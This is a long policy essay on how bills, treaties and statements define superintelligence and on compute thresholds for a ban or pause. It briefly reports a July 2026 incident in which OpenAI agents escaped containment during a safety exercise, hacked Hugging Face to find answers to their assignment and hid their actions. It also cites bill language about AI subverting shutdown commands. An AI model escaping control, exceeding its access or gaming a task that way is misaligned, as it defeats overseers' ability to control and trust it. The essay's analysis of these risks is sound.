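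The comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. Aguirre compares a bare language model to a person forced to talk at a fixed speed without stopping to think or using any equipment. Testing a model that way would understate what it can do. But human experts use equipment too, and if they may use AI, hardly any AI will ever significantly outperform them, since Alpöge working with Claude is at least as good as Claude alone. A legal definition would therefore need to specify that the humans work without AI, or at least without the system being tested.

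A model can fall short of superintelligence but need only a little more training to reach it. Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. A bomb normally takes about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 15%, and the same machines can do the rest. If three more weeks of reinforcement learning would make a finished model superintelligent, FLI's wording allows the model and forbids only those three weeks of training. That may be acceptable while one supervised company holds the model. It is much less so if the model's parameters are on the internet, where anyone with enough chips can finish the training.

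A system that equals the best human at every task, but never does better, also falls outside FLI's description. Exempting it would be strange, because no human comes near being the world's best at everything. Aguirre adds that such an AI doesn't tire, runs faster on more hardware, and can be copied by its owner along with everything it has learned. A thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed would outperform any human team at most things, even if no copy gave a better answer than the best human would. In practice, then, an AI that equals the best humans may be very close to one that far exceeds them.

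### Recognising it in advance

All these cases assume that somebody can examine the finished system. A prohibition on *development* has to work before that, and the main objection to the 2025 statement starts from there:

1. A ban on developing something needs a way to recognise that thing in advance.
2. People can recognise superintelligence only once it exists.
3. So the ban either takes effect too late or really forbids something else.

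Ball made most of this argument in Shapira's debate. He said that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe just by speculating, and that they must build at least large parts of it to find out. He also predicted that legislators, unable to define superintelligence, would ban a version number instead, accepting GPT-5 and GPT-6 but prohibiting GPT-7 because it sounded too scary.

A ban requires good evidence that a project would probably lead to the forbidden result, which is close to how thezvi reads the statement. It doesn't strictly require the ability to recognize that result in advance. Tegmark mentioned research that aims to make a deadly strain of bird flu airborne. Officials can refuse such an experiment because of what it is likely to produce, without first having a sample of the new virus. He also cited nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate a meltdown risk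 below one in 10,000 years before construction starts.

But for AI, that evidence is poor. Reactor engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody has an accepted method for calculating what a model will be able to do once trained. Forecasts of the Riemann proof were years too late. The expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers continuously. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050, according to Williams. People inside a lab can see more, but perhaps not much earlier. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October 2026, and he writes that he realised only during that work that the problem would be solved, so an inspector in his office might have had a few weeks' notice.

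The claim that superintelligence is recognisable only once it exists treats it as either wholly present or wholly absent, while Aguirre describes his categories as points on a continuous spectrum. If ability grows by degrees, a regulator can stop development before it reaches superintelligence. Tegmark told Ball about a test he had helped to design, which put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. Such a score can give warning, although this one measures progress towards AGI and does not directly measure ability beyond it.

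Gradual growth is an assumption, though, and it fits poorly with Tegmark's other views. In the same debate he warned that once machines improve themselves without humans, a month could bring more progress than a thousand years of ordinary research. Someone who expects that can't count on a regulator to see the score climb from 57% to 80% and step in. Ball expects slower change, so he could rely on such a test more easily, but he sees less need for it.

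People may also fail to recognise superintelligence after it exists. The Lean programs could confirm a proof that its own author had not mastered, because checking a formal proof is mechanical. No program can check a political strategy or a company's plans this way, and human judges may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a good one. Superhuman ability will probably be obvious first in mathematics and programming, where work is easy to check, and regulators may notice it late in the areas that worry them most.

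Tegmark accepts that the ban must therefore forbid something other than superintelligence itself. The statement names a goal, and in his view the law that serves it need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a system won't help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the US government. Laws often regulate a substitute for the thing they aim to prevent. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit the alcohol in a driver's blood in order to prevent dangerous driving.

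The reply answers the logical objection, but a law about harms also leaves terms undefined. Under Tegmark's version, a company must prove its case if "plausible experts" think its system could cause harm, so somebody has to decide which experts are plausible. Ball added that regulators usually certify parts and procedures, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, and don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He also expected the list of harms to grow to include job losses, which would let threatened industries block useful products.

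Timing is also a problem. The minimum rule Tegmark said he would be happy to start with applies before a company *launches* a system, whereas the 2025 statement is about *developing* one. If the danger begins when a company trains superintelligence or uses it internally, a test before launch comes too late. A regulator could demand the proof before training, as with reactors, but would then have to rely on the same poor predictions.

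### The quarrel over leaving the term undefined

When FLI released the statement in October 2025, the argument online was more about whether people should sign a demand that doesn't define superintelligence than about what the term means. Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to thezvi, Ball thinks any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Unless countries coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and if they do coordinate, they will need a global body with enormous power. Signing the short text commits nobody to either outcome. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called it a "Stop AI" letter.

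Ball's argument is strongest on what the signatures mean. FLI wanted to create common knowledge, but the signatures don't show what the signatories agree on. Ball suspected that many of them had vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and in Shapira's debate Tegmark agreed that their reasons differed widely. The retired admiral Mike Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon, like the senator Bernie Sanders, objected to workers becoming dependent on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned for human dignity. A rule that addressed Mullen's concern might not address Bannon's. By leaving superintelligence undefined, FLI gathered more signatures but learned less about what the signatories would accept. Whoever defines it later will decide most of what the ban does, without knowing which version the signatories support.

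The defenders sided with Tegmark's child-labour comparison. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people can say they care about something before working out specific plans. He also asked why even the implementation Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, signed the statement because he considered it common sense, and acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy proposal. Tegmark later told Ball that the vagueness was deliberate.

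thezvi added a lesson from 2023. FLI's earlier letter asked for a specific pause, and he thinks opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted that pause. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no policy at all, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. This supports vague wording if the aim is a broad list of names. It is weak support for a *prohibition* in vague wording, since company leaders could sign the 2023 sentence and carry on as before.

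Ball and Kokotajlo also discussed the two conditions for lifting the ban. Ball said that "until proven safe" troubled him, and that he would have stayed silent if the text had read "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who supposed FLI had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. But Ball's reaction makes sense, because a ban with conditions for ending it sounds like a working policy, and readers then reasonably ask how it would work. A flat "never" is easy to read as a moral declaration.

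thezvi argued that the ban would leave ordinary AI work alone for now, since its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. That was a good reply in October 2025, but it is already weaker. Williams describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and released 706 significant mathematical results at once that October, a month before the Riemann proof. Much of the system Ball expected around 2030 is arriving early. Legislators who want to define superintelligence before anyone builds it have less time than either side assumed.

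## How bills and governments define superintelligence

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, put a definition of superintelligence into a bill three weeks before FLI released its 2025 statement, which did not define the term. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on 29 September, would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Two bills to ban superintelligence followed in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British Parliament on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills with growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

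### The definitions side by side

The definitions use three kinds of test: how the system compares with humans, what it could do to a state, and whether it can modify itself.

| Text | Comparison with humans | Effect on the state | Self-modification | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | "Match or exceed", across "most domains or tasks" | None | Can potentially "modify or enhance its own functions" | Both, plus long autonomous operation |
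| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | "Match or exceed", across "a broad range" | Can disempower humanity, including by "undermining the U.S. government" | None | Either |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September, as reported | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Can destroy or disempower humanity | Outside the definition | Either |
| UK bill, section 3 | None | Can "neutralise" or "circumvent" state authorities | None | Effect on the state |

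Under S. 2938, a superintelligence must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". A system that lacks some of these abilities still counts if someone can "easily" modify it to have them. This includes a model that only answers questions but could act on its own if someone added a control program. The definition may also cover a model that needs three more weeks of training to become a superintelligence, depending on whether that much training counts as an easy modification.

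Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares AI with humans in nearly the same words as S. 2938, including "can easily be modified", but it drops autonomy and self-modification and changes "most domains" to "a broad range". Matching humans is enough by itself to qualify a system under the summary, while S. 2938 makes it one of three requirements. Under the summary, a system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with humans at ordinary tasks.

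Sen. Bernie Sanders' office used different wording again in a press release from the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Surpassing human intelligence is harder than matching it, but a system may need little intelligence to subvert a shutdown command.

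The sponsors released the full bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its human test as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also write "exceeds", without "match". If these are close paraphrases, the sponsors raised the threshold in two ways within three weeks. A system would have to exceed human performance, where matching it had been enough, and do so in most domains instead of a broad range. But the journalists may have shortened "match or exceed".

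The full bill brings back self-modification as a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", alongside deceiving humans and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with such characteristics, but Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. A ban on systems with any of these characteristics would matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because a system could be illegal long before it matched humans at most things.

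Section 3 of ControlAI's British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system with humans, and it does not specify whether the system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI, had help drafting the bill from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its page *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

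Sobel and ControlAI had earlier used another definition in a proposed amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the definition as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Section 3 of the later bill has no equivalent of "autonomously", so it could cover a model that does serious damage only when human hackers direct it.

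### Three systems under each definition

Three examples show how differently these texts work: a strong public model of late 2026, such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra; AlphaFold, a protein program that is superhuman but narrow; and a team of AI agents that specialises in breaking into computer networks.

| Definition | Strong public model | AlphaFold | Cyberattack team |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Possibly; self-modification is in doubt | No | No, unless its members are also strong general models |
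| Sanders–Casar summary | Yes against an ordinary adult; probably against a professional | No | Possibly, if it could undermine the US government |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as reported | Yes against an ordinary adult; doubtful against a professional | No | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity |
| UK section 3 | Only if it could overcome British authorities | No | Depends on British defences |

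The public model is the most important case, and the answer depends on whose performance counts as "human cognitive performance", which neither American bill specifies. It could be that of an ordinary adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world. Suppose a drafter lists 20 domains and a model performs as follows.

| Compared with | Domains where the model matches or exceeds | Domains where it exceeds |
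|---|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | 17 | 16 |
| A typical professional | 12 | 8 |
| The world's best | 3 | 2 |

"Most" means at least 11 of the 20 domains. A "match or exceed" rule covers this model if it is compared with an ordinary adult or a professional. A rule that requires exceeding humans covers it only if it is compared with an ordinary adult. "A broad range" has no minimum share, so 12 domains would surely be enough and eight might be. FLI's much stricter description would not cover the model on any row.

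The September summary probably already covers the best public models if the comparison is with an ordinary adult. As Aguirre noted, models scored at about expert level across the subjects of MMLU by early 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond describes current AI agents as exceeding human experts "along multiple dimensions". A leading public model can draft a contract, debug a program and read a chemistry paper, and an ordinary adult can't do all three. The model may still be worse at some things that adults find easy, such as running a household for a month, but "a broad range" allows many such failures.

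S. 2938's definition is harder to satisfy because of its other two conditions, though the drafting weakens both. The autonomy condition requires only that the AI "can enable a device or software" to operate autonomously, so a good control program helps a model meet it. The self-modification condition requires only that the device "potentially exhibit the capacity" to make changes that "could plausibly" circumvent control. An agent that can edit its own control program may meet that condition. If the condition instead requires the agent to improve the underlying model without human help, a public model that customers can't retrain probably doesn't meet it.

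AlphaFold falls outside every definition because it is good at only one subject and can't fight or deceive anyone. The UK bill would also exclude the drug-discovery model that designed 40,000 toxic agents, even though its designs could endanger the country. Section 3 requires the damage to come from an ability to overcome the authorities, which a chemical design program doesn't have.

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders' office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The incident shows that agents can circumvent human control without modifying themselves, so a definition that requires self-modification could miss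 this kind of danger. But breaking into one company is far from disempowering humanity, and it doesn't establish that the agents could overcome a state.

### A test that depends on the defender

Suppose that a team of AI agents can disable the computers of Britain's police and intelligence services because those computers all run the same outdated software, and that the outage would seriously damage national security. The team is very likely a superintelligence under section 3. If the authorities then install an update that blocks the attack, the team is no longer a superintelligence, even though its code hasn't changed.

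If a(x) is the strongest attack that a system x can make and D is the strongest attack that the authorities can withstand, section 3 covers x roughly when

a(x) > D.

The developer controls only a(x). D rises when the government improves its defences, so the ban covers fewer systems. If the government neglects them, a system that was legal last year can come to count as a superintelligence even though its owner hasn't changed it. A stronger country could also allow systems that a weaker one with the same law would forbid.

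There is a good argument for this, since the danger of an attack system depends on what it can attack, and a national security law might as well be based on that danger. Section 3 also avoids having to count cognitive tasks, so it doesn't matter whether mathematics is one subject or 960.

But a developer needs to know before training whether the result will be legal, and governments keep their defences secret. The authorities will also increasingly defend themselves with AI, so D will rise with the best defensive models. The legal limit will then move much as a limit set at "the best current model" would. Section 3 therefore will not satisfy a campaigner who wants superintelligence banned at a fixed level of ability.

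The test has little to do with intelligence. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. This exempts a computer virus that follows fixed instructions, but an adaptive virus could qualify even if it could not hold a conversation. The American alternative test, disempowering humanity, is less likely to cover such simple systems because its bar is so high. The September summary lowers that bar by including "undermining the U.S. government", which a determined propaganda campaign might do. People have run such campaigns without AI.

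### Intent, recklessness and good purposes in the UK bill

Section 7 of the British draft makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or make its development easier, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Neither requires that a superintelligence exist. This partly answers Dean Ball's objection that people can recognise superintelligence only once it exists, because a court would judge what the developer was trying to do or what risk it ran.

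To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show that there was a substantial risk that the work could lead to a superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The draft presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved certain dangerous skills, such as cyberattack, that are covered by its wider rules on precursors. It also treats a developer as reckless, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if the developer breached government-prescribed precautions and the breach is materially connected with the risk.

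Three hypothetical companies illustrate how the law would apply. Company A sets out to build a system that can outmanoeuvre any intelligence service, and plans to lend it to the British government. It commits the intentional offence. Company B trains a model for office work and ignores test results showing that it is becoming very good at breaking into secure networks. It is probably reckless, and the ignored results would be evidence of that. Company C trains a similar model, but follows the required precautions, investigates every warning and stops when a reasonable developer would. It is probably innocent even if its model later turns out to be more capable than anyone expected.

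Under Section 7, Company A can't defend itself against the intentional offence by arguing that its work was meant to bring benefits of any kind, followed voluntary safety rules, or was a by-product of research for other purposes. This is harsh but hard to avoid, because practically every AI developer expects its work to benefit people, and a defence of good purpose would leave almost nobody to convict. A system able to overcome the army would also be just as able to do so if its makers had built it to cure cancer.

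A court judging recklessness would have to consider any extra precautions the developer took, but disregard those "designed to manage risks arising from" a superintelligence instead of preventing one. If a company built a superintelligence in a sealed underground laboratory, for example, the court could not count the seals in the company's favor. The bill differs here from FLI's statement, which would eventually allow superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

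Deploying or operating a superintelligence is also an offence, but only if intentional. The draft doesn't specify whether the operator must know that the system is a superintelligence or only intend to switch it on. The difference matters because a cut in police computer security can make a system count as a superintelligence. An individual has a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in forbidden activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

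The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court must also order the models, data and equipment involved to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

### A permanent ban beside a temporary pause

Under the American ban, nobody could ever develop or deploy a superintelligence. The ban would also pause "advanced AI" until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan reports that this term covers any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Violating either rule would carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

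This arrangement makes sense only if superintelligence is well above today's advanced AI. Otherwise, the same model falls into both classes. A leading public model surely counts as advanced AI, so its developer would expect to wait for the new rules and apply for permission. But if the model also matches humans across a broad range of tasks, the developer could not get permission. The department's duties would include supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so officials might have to delete a product that millions of people already use.

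The sponsors almost certainly don't want that. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. Sanders, talking to Cappelletti, described superintelligence as still to come, "when it becomes smarter than human beings". The reported wording of the full bill fits these aims better than the summary does. Even so, to create a clear gap between the two tiers, a drafter would need to specify which humans the test refers to, and should probably choose the best ones.

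Loose wording does much less harm in S. 2938, which does not ban AI at any level of intelligence. Developers of systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, data or model parameters on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only what the Energy Department studies and recommends. If officials wrongly classified a model as superintelligent, Congress would receive a misleading report. Sanders and Casar took much of that definition and attached prison sentences to it, so their wording needs to be considerably more precise.

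The British draft has no general pause for a wider class of advanced AI, and its ban on superintelligence has no end date.

### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

While legislators were defining superintelligence as a level of ability, the White House began using the word for AI in general. Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", as Roll Call reported. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that he also issued an executive order to rename AI across federal agencies.

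The accord is no use as a threshold. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its contents as internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), these commitments are not legally binding and concern frontier AI systems, meaning the most advanced models of the day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. A company can therefore sign the accord without having built superintelligence in Bostrom's sense or promising not to build it.

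The new usage spread quickly through the government. By 30 September, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a nine-year-old web page of the US standards agency, was using the term for the agency's general work on AI. The picture at the top still illustrates areas such as health, energy and cars. In that sense, a program that schedules wind turbine maintenance is super intelligence, so a ban on super intelligence would be absurd.

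Hammond's think tank also renamed its AI programme, but he uses "Super Intelligence" more narrowly, for persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts in several respects and may soon do so in every cognitive domain. His definition excludes chess engines and spam filters but includes present agents, so its threshold is also well below FLI's.

A bill can avoid this drift by defining its own terms, as all three do, but a petition or a diplomatic statement has no such safeguard. Sanders wants the United States and China to agree on a ban on superintelligence, and his bill would direct officials to seek international agreements. If one country uses the word to mean all AI and the other uses it to mean a level of ability that is still far off, they could announce an agreement without having agreed on what to ban.

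### Objections and prospects

The British government avoided endorsing any definition well before Sobel presented his bill. In a written answer in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as the source of evidence on the risks.

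Section 3 deals fairly well with the part of this uncertainty that is about words, because people can disagree about what intelligence is and still agree that no private company should own a system able to defeat the police and the army. It doesn't resolve uncertainty about whether such a system is possible or when it might arrive. Sobel argues that this uncertainty is a reason to act now, since delaying international talks makes it more likely that AI will escape control. He counts more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support binding rules on the most powerful AI, though supporting rules in general doesn't commit them to his definition.

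Ministers have refused to support the ban but are "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Since Sobel's definition is also about national security, the two sides may disagree more about whether to make research a crime than about which dangers matter. The bill is unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without government sponsorship, and such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

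Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill have focused more on the policy than on the definition. Some, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies set limits based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the worry that a Chinese laboratory would continue. The bill's instruction to seek agreements abroad responds to that worry better, though the domestic pause would begin before any were signed.

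Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, supported the bill in statements that Cappelletti quotes. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on weaker rules. The bill did not yet have a number on the day the sponsors released its full text.

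S. 2938 has support from both parties but has moved slowly. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered there, unless opposition from the AI industry stopped it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no debate on the Senate floor.

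## Turning either line into a compute limit

Under the definitions in the three bills, a developer can't know before training starts whether the resulting model will be legal. Most people who have tried to write a pause as an enforceable rule have therefore limited training compute. Such a limit can stand in for either line, if set at GPT-4's training compute to stop more powerful models or at a level that seems too low to produce superintelligence.

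### Why compute

The most detailed attempt is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They would prefer to limit training by the finished system's abilities, but nobody can predict those with confidence, whereas a developer can calculate the training compute beforehand from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text.

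Compute also requires hardware that outsiders can find. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. The usual unit for counting chips is Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether the services could find one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

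Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject tests for dangerous abilities as the trigger for a pause because people can only test for dangers they have thought of. They instead propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt all training above a compute threshold. Some controls would be built into the chips, such as a cap on operations or a licence that expires. Others would track who owns the chips or limit the number that companies can make and export.

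A threshold can apply to total FLOP or to FLOP per second, the speed of the machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered memory speed and the connections between chips, but thought these too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, since it is, as Aguirre puts it, a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It is an especially poor measure for specialised systems. AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so a drug-discovery model that designs nerve agents could easily stay under any proposed limit. A compute limit makes sense only for people who are mainly worried about general ability.

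### The main numbers on one scale

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the figure low-precision. The other numbers are easier to compare as multiples of that estimate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1/2,100 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²³ | 1/210 | Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models |
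| 10²⁴ | 1/21 | Draft treaty: ban on new training |
| 10²⁵ | About 1/2 | EU AI Act: extra duties; Aguirre: reporting; Sanders–Casar bill: temporary pause |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates |
| 10²⁶ | About 5 | California's SB 53: transparency duties; S. 2938: federal testing |
| 10²⁷ | About 48 | Aguirre: ban |

The laws already in force use compute to decide who has extra duties. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". That puts the model in a class with "systemic risk", but doesn't make it illegal. The European Commission can also put a model in that class because of its test results or impact, whatever its compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a since-rescinded 2023 US executive order. If a transparency law covers a harmless model,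 the developer has some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban would prevent the model from being built. The British bill treats compute more broadly, as one of several precursors to superintelligence.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell from a finished model's scores whether it exceeds a limit, though an inspector who can see the hardware records would do much better.

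The first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Based on past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so the site could reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ in roughly two months. When Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025, it was more than any existing model had used.

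### Why a treaty against superintelligence stops below GPT-4

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". If a developer exceeds the compute limits without permission, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a training run would produce it. However, an unauthorised weather model of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would also count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

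Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP as the ceiling for new training because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with 2025 algorithms. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They also wanted a buffer because developers keep getting more ability from the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, which they place near the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

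The limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were available to download. The drafters don't think anyone could stop people from running these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications.

A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and a compute estimate, then wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to do that much training. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the line by accident, and models trained with this much compute have so far seemed innocuous. Monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also show the coalition how quickly algorithms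 were improving despite its rules.

The treaty would allow up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At a realistic but optimistic speed, these would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 42 years to match the total used to train GPT-4. The drafters call their numbers best guesses, and would consider lowering the chip limit to eight.

If "more powerful than GPT-4" means more training compute, the treaty's limit is about 21 times lower than the 2023 letter's. Someone who objects only to superintelligence could therefore end up supporting a rule against training GPT-4 again, which the letter would allow. The treaty needs a large safety margin because it would have to keep the whole world below an unknown danger point, potentially for decades, whereas FLI wanted to hold a few labs roughly where they were for six months. Under the treaty, people could still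 run the models they already had.

But proposals to prevent superintelligence can set very different limits. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. He relies on strict legal liability and licensing to prevent that, with the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. Scher and colleagues rely more on the cap, which is a good reason for them to set it lower.

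DeepSeek-V3 used about a seventh of GPT-4's compute, measured in FLOP, but was much more capable. A ceiling at a twenty-first of GPT-4's compute therefore might not keep models below GPT-4's ability.

### How quickly a ceiling goes out of date

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months. A model that takes C₀ to train today will fall under a limit L after

t = h × log₂(C₀/L) months.

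For GPT-4 and the treaty's ceiling, C₀/L is 21, and log₂ 21 is about 4.4. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 halves every eight months, it falls below 10²⁴ FLOP about 35 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is February 2026.

The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares it with a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025), and says the three agree well. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the threefold figure comes from the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

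Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of ability, using the method behind Epoch's index. To measure how much extra compute improves ability, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares a training recipe but varies in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to better algorithms and data. Their central result is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, or halves about every 4.6 months. At that rate, GPT-4's ability would have fallen under the ceiling after only 20 months, in November 2024.

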